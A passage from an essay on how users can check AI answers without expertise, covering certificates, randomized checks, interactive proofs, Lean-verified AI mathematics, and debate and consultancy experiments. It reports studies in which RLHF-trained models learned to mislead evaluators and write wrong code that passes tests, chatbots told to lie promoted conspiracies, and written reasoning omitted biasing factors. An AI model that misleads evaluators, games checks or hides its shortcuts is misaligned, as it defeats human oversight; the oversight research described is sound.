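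The hit rate may also overstate how well the AI catches errors in the new translation, because the reader invented the planted errors, whereas those in the new translation are the AI's own. If the AI learned that the Santali verb for "lend" means "sell", it may catch every change the reader makes and still approve that mistake. The reader should therefore also have the AI translate the twenty unaltered sentences from scratch and compare the results with the aunt's translation. This would reveal the mistake if the verb appears in the old letter.

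## Answers that can be checked without expertise

An AI that does well on a spot test may still get the next question wrong. A user can check some answers directly, even without the skill to find them.

Suppose someone asks an AI for the factors of 8051, and it answers 83 and 97. Someone without the answer might divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. The factors are a certificate, which is material supplied with an answer that lets someone confirm the answer even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

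A user who asks an AI for two factors of 8051 can check the answer by multiplying them. If the product is 8051, the answer is correct, whereas a second AI's agreement would only make it more likely to be correct. Because the user does the arithmetic, the check works regardless of how often the AI errs, what text it learned from or what its developer wants users to believe.

If the AI said instead that 8051 was prime, the user would have no factors to multiply. Mathematicians have found certificates for prime numbers too, but confirming that something doesn't exist is usually harder than confirming an example of it.

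### Checks that use random numbers

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, A and B, a computer combines each row of A with each column of B. If both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an AI claims that a table C is the product. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this with much less computation.

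The user tosses a coin for each column of C and writes the results as a list of zeros and ones, *r*. The user multiplies B by *r*, then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by *r*. If C is right,

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

If the two sides differ, C is wrong. Each round takes at most about three million multiplications, so 20 rounds take at most about 6% of the work of computing the product.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI gives 51 instead of 50.

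| Coin tosses *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The check misses this error half the time, and it misses errors in a table of any size at most half the time. Suppose an entry in column *j* of C is off by *d*. In that entry's row, the two sides differ by *d* times the coin toss for column *j*, plus any contribution from errors in other columns. Switching that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference by *d*, so the two sides can match for at most one of the two results. After 20 rounds with new tosses, a wrong table has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing.

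Unlike an AI's repeated checks of its own work, the coin tosses are independent, because the user makes them. The user has to toss the coins after receiving C, since an AI that had *r* in advance could return a wrong table that passes.

### When consistency is enough

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed looking for checks like this for computer programs in general. Their checker takes a possibly buggy program and one input. It almost always approves if the program is right on every input, and almost always reports a bug if the program's output for this input is wrong. It may run the program on other inputs, but its own work must take much less time than computing the answer. A checker that fast can't be another copy of the program, so it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

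Blum worked with Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld on functions whose structure makes consistency much stronger evidence than it usually is. Suppose a program P should multiply any number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits. If every sum also keeps only its last three digits, a correct program satisfies

$$P(x)+P(y)=P(x+y)$$

A tester can check this equation on random pairs without knowing any of the products. A program that returns 0 for every input would pass, and so would one that multiplies by 38. But Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that if the equation fails for only a small share δ of pairs, P multiplies by one fixed number on all but at most a share 2δ of its inputs.

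If 300 random pairs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the equation fails for no more than 1% of pairs, so P uses the same multiplier on at least 98% of inputs. To check whether that multiplier is 37, the tester picks random values of *x* and subtracts P(*x*) from P(*x* + 1). The difference equals the multiplier at least 96% of the time.

This equation links every input to all the others, so wrong outputs can satisfy it only if they all come from the same wrong multiplier. By contrast, the answers to a yes-or-no question and its opposite constrain only each other.

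The same equation can correct errors that repeat. If P always gets 612 wrong, the user can pick a random number *r* and add P(*r*) to P(612 − *r*) instead. Each of those inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so if P errs on at most 2% of inputs, the sum is right at least 96% of the time. Taking the most common result of several tries makes an error very unlikely.

All this requires a program whose outputs don't depend on earlier questions, and a rule that connects each answer to the answers to random other questions. Translation has no such rule, because nobody can work out what a Santali sentence means by combining the meanings of two random ones.

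### Questioning a more powerful source

An interactive proof is a series of questions that lets a user confirm a claim when no single certificate is available. A standard example, by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, uses graphs, which are sets of named dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots in one can turn it into the other.

If two railway maps are isomorphic, an AI can prove it by listing which station matches which. If they aren't, there is no such list, and two maps of 20 stations have about 2.4 quintillion possible matchings to rule out. The user can test the AI's claim that the maps differ as follows:

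1. Secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. Copy that map with the stations shuffled and renamed at random.
3. Show the AI the copy and ask which map it came from.

If the maps really differ, a capable enough AI can always tell which one was copied. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The test works like a blind tasting for someone who claims they can tell two wines apart.

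The user ends up nearly certain that the maps differ but doesn't find out where. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that someone who follows this procedure learns only that the claim is true. A wrong answer from the AI is less informative, because the maps may be isomorphic or the AI may be unable to tell them apart.

Adi Shamir proved that the yes-or-no problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (PSPACE), even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. This theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers problems such as whether the first player can force a win in many board games, where a full winning strategy would be far too long for anyone to read.

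The proof turns such a question into a claim about a very long sum, which the user then checks one variable at a time. Suppose an AI claims that the values of

$$p(x,y)=3xy+x+1$$

add up to 10 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 9. A user could add up four cases, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

The user instead asks for a formula in *x* alone that gives the sum over both values of *y*. The right formula is 5*x* + 2, which gives 2 when *x* is 0 and 7 when *x* is 1, for a total of 9. To support its claim of 10, the AI must give a wrong formula, such as 6*x* + 2. The user then picks a random whole number for *x* from 0 to 100, say 40. The AI's formula gives 242, but the right value is 202.

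The AI must now defend the false claim that *p*(40, 0) and *p*(40, 1) add up to 242, so its formula in *y* must also be wrong. The user picks a random value of *y*, works out *p*(40, *y*) directly and compares the result with the formula's value. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a wrong formula matches the right one for at most one of the 101 possible numbers. The false claim has at most about a 2% chance of passing both rounds, and the user can make that chance as small as they like by choosing from a wider range of numbers. With 100 variables, the user needs 100 rounds.

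A more powerful AI is no better at cheating, because it has to give its formula before the user picks a number, and two different lines cross at most once. But finding the right formulas for a hard problem can take more computing power than any real AI has.

### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained language models to provide proofs of this kind. They imagine Bob, a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob can't tell whether 42 is right just from the model's 90% score on algebra tests. He can if the model also gives a proof that he can check, and this guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and access to the exact procedure he will use to check it.

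Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. For 8051 and 4559 it is 97. Both are multiples of 97, but that doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. The model can rule one out by supplying two more numbers, 17 and −30, called Bézout coefficients:

$$17\times 8051-30\times 4559=97$$

Anything that divides both 8051 and 4559 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 97.

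The researchers trained small models on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. One model learned from examples of valid proofs. Another also received rewards for proofs that passed the check, and a third learned from examples that included intermediate steps. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many answers without a valid proof were still right.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof | Right answers among the rest |
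|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
| Examples, then rewards | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

A valid proof guarantees that the answer is right, but a missing or faulty proof may be only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and for the first model it is almost no evidence.

The experiment shows that models can learn to give certificates, but any computer can find a greatest common divisor without a language model, so it doesn't show that they can do this for harder questions. Each ability also required a separately trained model. Developers have since widely adopted a version of the reward method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution as a proof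 without changing the answer.

When a person does the checking, the guarantee is only as good as that person's judgement. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the person can confirm valid steps and find errors before getting too tired, and warns that another language model in the same role won't automatically meet it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing checkers to make mistakes. But someone who can't judge any step about Santali grammar still can't take part.

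### Proofs that a computer checks

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. The Xena Project's blog on computer-checked mathematics reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn, came with code for the proof assistant Lean.

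That pattern alone is weak evidence for Lean. All three withdrawals came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error was likely to be in one of those anyway. The better reason to trust Lean is how it works. An author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones and a few axioms. A step that relies on a wrong sign fails, even if it looks natural to a reader.

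A proof in this form is a certificate, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In early December 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that the paper is five pages long and passed a machine check. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space. In ordinary space, a rotation keeps its axis in place. The question was whether every operator of a certain kind must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself, and Claude constructed one that doesn't.

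*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate checkers accepted every step. Two papers from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer, but with the proof checked, a reader no longer has to choose between trusting them and trusting Claude.

### What a checked proof leaves to the reader

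Lean establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to make sure that the statement means what its author says it means. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\geq 3$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it. A misstatement that is true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it even though it is the wrong theorem.

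The audit of the invariant subspace proof examined the statement as well as the steps. Mathematicians had known similar examples for a broader class of spaces, called Banach spaces, since the 1980s. The open question was about Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary geometry. Go Check Yourself traced each term to its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. As another check, it removed the requirement that the smaller parts of the space be closed. The claim is false without that requirement, and Lean rejected the proof.

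The Xena Project found that, for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that all the code covered the main results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that the company counted 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts. Even careful authors can overstate what they have checked. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

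Reading the statement can itself be a huge task. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. A writer for the Xena Project hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's code had proved it. The proof is some evidence, since a mistaken definition would often make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence than having someone read the definitions.

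A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the English argument. An AI that translates an English proof into Lean can change the reasoning until the Lean proof passes. The theorem is still proved if it is stated correctly in Lean, but a reader who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume Lean has checked it.

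The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but the proof checker Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's developers had a fix for theirs an hour after receiving the bug report.

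In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which a second checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compares relying on one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura disagrees, arguing that independent checkers still work because it took two different bugs to get a false proof past both. Both points seem fair, since separately written checkers are unlikely to miss the same ordinary mistake, but a program searching for a false proof that passes both may find one that exploits a bug in each. In a third checker, lean4lean, the handling of the relevant definitions was copied from Lean, along with Lean's bug.

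Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a mistake in con-leche's design could make it accept a false theorem only if the official kernel had also accepted a false proof about con-leche. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche remain possible, so the developers made another version in a different language. Breitner, who supervised the work, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. He hadn't seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

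A user who doesn't know mathematics can't read the statement of the invariant subspace theorem and has to rely on someone who can. This is still a great improvement, because the expert only has to understand a few definitions instead of following the whole proof. However, running the check can take unusual resources. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author could compile it only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

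### Which practical questions come with a test

Interactive proofs require a precise mathematical definition of the right answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies tasks that also depend on something outside the calculation, such as human judgement or the contents of the web. It cites a proof that no efficient method works for all such tasks. If the result depends on a thousand human judgements all being right, the checker has to verify each one.

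Chen, Kalai and Xi show that checking becomes possible again if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of those judgements change. If errors in 1% of them would not change the result, the user has to verify only hundreds, even if the task used millions. The answer to whether the letter is mostly about family is fairly robust, but the answer to whether the uncle is selling a field or renting it out may depend on one verb. Even when the answer is robust, someone has to verify some of the judgements, and the letter's reader has nobody who can.

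A company's claims about its AI's accuracy also need checking. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how an auditor can check such claims with little work. Suppose the auditor collects 400 new Santali sentences and the company grades its AI's translation of each one. If the company's reported accuracy is off by five percentage points, at least 20 of its grades must be wrong. An auditor who regrades 60 randomly chosen translations has at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong grade. The auditor regrades 60 translations instead of 400, but still needs all 400 sentences and a Santali speaker to grade the 60.

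Many everyday questions need no expert, because users can see for themselves whether an answer does what they wanted.

| Question | Test the user can perform | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How can a program sort this list? | Run the code and look at the result | Whether it works on other lists |
| How can I stop this tap dripping? | Make the repair and watch the tap | Whether a cheaper repair would have worked |
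| How do I drive to this village? | Follow the route on a map | Whether there is a shorter route |
| What is causing this cough? | None that settles it | – |
| Who owned this field in 1890? | None without records | – |
| What does this Santali sentence mean? | None without another source | – |

A user can sometimes ask the AI for a certificate that proves the part of the answer the test doesn't check. To show that no route is shorter than 12 kilometres, the AI can label every junction on the map with a number, with 0 at the user's home and 12 at the village. The user checks that no road connects two junctions whose numbers differ by more than the road's length in kilometres. Any route must then be at least 12 kilometres long, because driving a kilometre can raise the number by at most one. The user needs an accurate map, but not a method for finding the shortest route.

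Code is harder to certify, because a few successful runs don't cover every input. A program could pass by storing the expected answers to tests that the AI had seen. The user can avoid this by choosing new inputs after the AI has written the code, as Freivalds's check requires. If the program sorts lists, the user can also check every result by confirming that the list is in order and that nothing has been added or lost.

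The outcome a user can see doesn't establish whether a diagnosis is right, because several illnesses can respond to the same drug. A laboratory test could help, but it would be an independent source rather than a certificate. For the field in 1890, the AI can describe a land register, but if nobody can consult the register, the description is just another claim by the AI.

An AI could also supply a dictionary and grammar with its translation of the letter and show how every sentence follows from them. The reader could check each step and still be misled, because the dictionary and grammar would come from the same AI.

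Parts of a letter may still be easier to check. Suppose the uncle lists the prices of three fields and then gives the total. The reader can have the AI translate each line in a separate conversation, then add up the prices themselves. If the sum matches the total, the AI probably read the numbers correctly, because it couldn't have adjusted them to fit without seeing the lines together. The reader still won't know whether the uncle wants to sell the fields or buy them.

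## Explanations and cross-examination

When an answer comes without a certificate, the user can still ask the AI to explain it. Suppose the reader of the Santali letter asks why the AI thinks the uncle wants to sell the field. The AI replies that one word means "field", that the next is the verb "sell", and that the verb's ending shows he hasn't sold it yet. These are three more claims about Santali that the reader can't judge.

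### Judging the argument or the arguer

According to Goldman, a novice can get direct justification from an expert's argument by judging its premises and steps, or indirect justification by judging how well the expert argues.

Readers can easily mistake understanding a claim for having direct justification to believe it. Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice doesn't understand from those that a novice understands but can't assess. An AI is very good at rewriting technical claims in plain words. It might turn a remark about a verb's aspect into "this ending means he hasn't done it yet", which the reader can follow but is no better able to verify.

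Goldman developed indirect justification for a novice who watches two rival experts, and it is much weaker when there is only one speaker. Suppose 80% of an AI's arguments are right, and a rival expert raises an objection the AI can't answer against 60% of the wrong arguments and 5% of the right ones. If the rival raises no such objection to an argument, it is about 90% likely to be right. A reader who knows no Santali might raise such an objection against only 10% of the wrong arguments and 5% of the right ones. If the AI can answer all of the reader's questions, the probability rises only from 80% to about 81%.

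Goldman also cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for that manner, as in adversarial legal systems. The market for chatbots is similar, because developers train them partly on what people like to read.

An AI's explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites research in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers. This doesn't matter if the user can check the premises, because a sound argument supports its conclusion wherever it came from. But if the user can't check them, the explanation may hide the fact that the AI was guessing.

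### Questioning an advisor who may be wrong

Researchers have used a set-up called consultancy to measure how well people do when they question a single advisor. They tell the advisor to argue for one of two answers, and the assigned answer is right half the time. A judge who doesn't know whether it is right questions the advisor and then picks an answer. Researchers usually compare consultancy with debate, in which two advisors argue for opposite answers in front of the same judge.

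In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, took turns as advisors and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the advisors had read. Advisors could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI advisors.

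*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. There was no hidden text to quote from. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the three experiments.

| Advisor | Judges | One advisor | Two opposed advisors |
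|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language models | 54% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | People | 49% | 58% |

The rows come from different experiments with different questions, so comparisons within a row are the most useful. Two opposed advisors did better in every row except the one for GPT-4 in 2023, where the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 was then bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. Skilled human advisors who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

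Michael and colleagues also examined why judges failed. In 52% of the mistakes with a single human advisor, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest advisor. In a debate, the opponent would have had a reason to produce it. Some judges did draw out the right passage by careful questioning, but they could rely on the quotations being genuine, whereas the reader of the letter can't be sure that the AI's account of a Santali verb is accurate.

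A more persuasive advisor makes consultancy worse. If judges accept a share *a* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, and the advisor is right half the time, their accuracy is

$$\frac{a+(1-w)}{2}$$

If an advisor argues for the wrong answer half the time and always persuades the judge, the judge is right only 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues made advisors more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and use the most convincing one. This made a language model acting as judge less accurate when it heard from a single advisor, because the added persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones, but more accurate when it heard from two opposed advisors.

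Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed beforehand, so their results show whether the advisor helped. People's accuracy went from 51% to 49% after consultancy, where they heard from a single advisor, a change well within chance. After debate, it rose from 41% to 58%. The accuracy of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy. It also fell after debate, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

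An advisor who shares the user's opinion may be particularly unhelpful. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3% when the advisor argued for what they already believed. Consulting an advisor tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth has an advantage in conversation, where a false position should be harder to defend. Its 3,996 American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more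 informative when it promoted the theory. But arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments.

### When the advisor is usually right

A real chatbot normally argues for the answer it would have given anyway, rather than being assigned the wrong answer half the time. Since that answer is usually right, a user could do fairly well by believing everything the chatbot says. Questioning it is worthwhile only if doing so helps the user judge answers more accurately than believing everything would.

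Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied this version, called open consultancy, with language models as judges. The advisor, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the right answer to 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones, so they could not detect its errors by how convincing it was. When a second advisor argued against the first, judges rejected far more of the first advisor's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones. In a related test, three rounds of questions worked no better than one.

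*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the situation of the letter's reader. The researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely but had no other source, and they knew that it was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

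Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% of the time after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had believed the AI's direct answers. The figures imply that they rejected 72 of its 192 wrong answers (38%) and about 100 of its 576 right ones (about 18%), so questioning did help them tell the two apart. But right answers were three times as common, so participants rejected more right answers than wrong ones and were less accurate than if they had believed the AI every time.

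Questioning achieved even less than those 72 successes suggest. In 20 of them, the AI simply gave the right answer this time, and in another 12 the participant had misclicked, learned nothing useful, already known the answer or broken the rules. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Cross-examination therefore visibly worked on about one wrong answer in five.

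In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examination was part of the reason. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions. But people with a chatbot could also have done better because they answered what they knew and left the rest to the chatbot, which wouldn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject.

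### What explanations do to readers

Most users read an explanation without interrogating it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, its arguments both for and against the claim, or passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how often participants were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation had reached the right verdict. (A fifth group saw both the passages and the explanation.)

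| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Correct explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. People who read the verdicts with the explanations were right 74% of the time, so they too would have done slightly better by believing every verdict.

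People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about the burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that showed it was true. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. An explanation with consistent but invented details is much harder to catch. When ChatGPT argued for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins, it repeated the ranking as if Wikipedia confirmed it.

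Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an AI's help improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify, a criterion that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adopts. Si and colleagues' results fit this well. Readers took one minute to judge each claim with ChatGPT's explanations and two and a half with Wikipedia passages, but the explanations mostly gave them more statements to believe. The passages gave them something to compare the claim with, as genuine quotations did for Michael and colleagues' judges.

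### Training for approval

Contradictions are a useful warning sign only while AI systems produce them, and some training removes them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for responses that people approve of, or that another model predicts people would approve of. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small, openly available models. Some answered questions about long passages, and others wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output before and after the training.

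| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewards for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. Suppose evaluators accept 85% of right answers both before and after training. In the first row, their acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 2.1 before training and only 1.3 afterwards. If an answer had even odds of being right, their acceptance would raise its chance to 67% before training but only 57% afterwards.

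Training removed the faults that had revealed the models' wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and chose or invented better evidence for it. The programs the models wrote became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the effect isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. The models were also much weaker than those people use now, so the percentages are out of date, but the incentive remains wherever developers reward answers that nobody can check. The evaluators also had a passage to read or a program to run, and the reader of the letter has neither.

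### Which questions are worth asking

A user with only one AI can still look for the other side of an argument, for example by asking for the strongest case that the uncle is selling the field, then the strongest case that he is renting it out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy. Unlike in a debate, the AI argues each case without replying to the other, so it doesn't try to refute false premises.

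This tactic has the best experimental support of those here, but the results are mixed. Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were right more often than the other half when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably better (73% compared with 69%), and their probability estimates were worse. In Si and colleagues' experiment, seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, the tactic improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than 40% of the questions. It may be worthwhile with a more reliable AI if a wrong answer would be costly, as when the reader is about to send money for the field.

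Comparing the two explanations can also reveal that both support the same verdict, because ChatGPT sometimes couldn't keep up the side it had to argue. Participants gave this as the reason for about 27% of their judgements. Such agreement is a clue only if the model argues badly for what it takes to be false, and Wen and colleagues' results show that training can remove this weakness.

Recchia and colleagues taught participants to ask again by putting each possible answer to the AI as a true-or-false question in a new chat. They also told participants to ask for specific facts first and for detailed reasoning. Participants still did worse than the AI alone. The experiment didn't test each tactic separately, so resetting the chat may have helped a little, but a reset can't expose an error that the AI repeats every time.

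Pressing the AI to reconsider is riskier. The most successful questioner in the same study had long exchanges that led GPT-3.5 to rethink its first answer. When the researchers had the model imitate that person's questions on 72 new problems, its accuracy rose from 75% to about 85%. This was the best result among 192 participants, so some of it was probably luck. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models often became less accurate when they tried to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. An AI may also change its answer under pressure just to give in to the user.

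Questions are most valuable when they elicit smaller claims that the user can judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a reply as evidence only if it lets the user run a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Replies that only clarify something don't count. Its example is an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 50 requirements, and the organiser checks ten at random against the speakers' and rooms' records. The organiser has a 92% chance of finding a violation if ten requirements are violated, but only a 20% chance if one is.

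The organiser, not the AI, has to make the random choice, as with Freivalds's coin tosses. More checks mean more chances for human error. If the organiser misreads 2% of the entries and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, ten checks will reject a good schedule 18% of the time. Breaking a hard argument into steps can have the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

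The reader of the letter can get a few claims of this kind by asking the AI which Santali word it reads as "field" and where else that word appears. The reader can then look for the same signs in those places. If the signs aren't there, the explanation is wrong. If they are, the AI has at least described the letter accurately, though the word could still mean "boat".

Questions can also narrow a large disagreement, even when the user can't settle it. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, one problem was to choose which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's explanation showed that the choice depended on whether *klaku* or *krixa* was the word for crying, which anyone with a Lojban dictionary could quickly check. The reader of the Santali letter could likewise learn which verb the sale depends on, and would then need a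 Santali speaker to translate only that word instead of the whole letter.

Finally, a user can ask the AI to report its own shortcuts, such as sentences it skipped, words it couldn't read and meanings it guessed from context. The user would have trouble finding these any other way, so an admission is worth following up. A report of no shortcuts is much weaker evidence, because models' accounts of their reasoning can leave out what influenced their answers, and a model that developers reward for approval has an incentive to hide its shortcuts. The reports would be more informative if developers rewarded them only for honesty, regardless of what people thought of the answer. Even an honest report covers only what the AI can recognise as a shortcut, which doesn't include errors it learned as facts.

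## How often people notice an automated advisor's errors

A check exposes an error only if someone runs it and notices the result. Psychologists have measured how often people check for and notice errors in cockpit displays, factory alarms and, more recently, language models.

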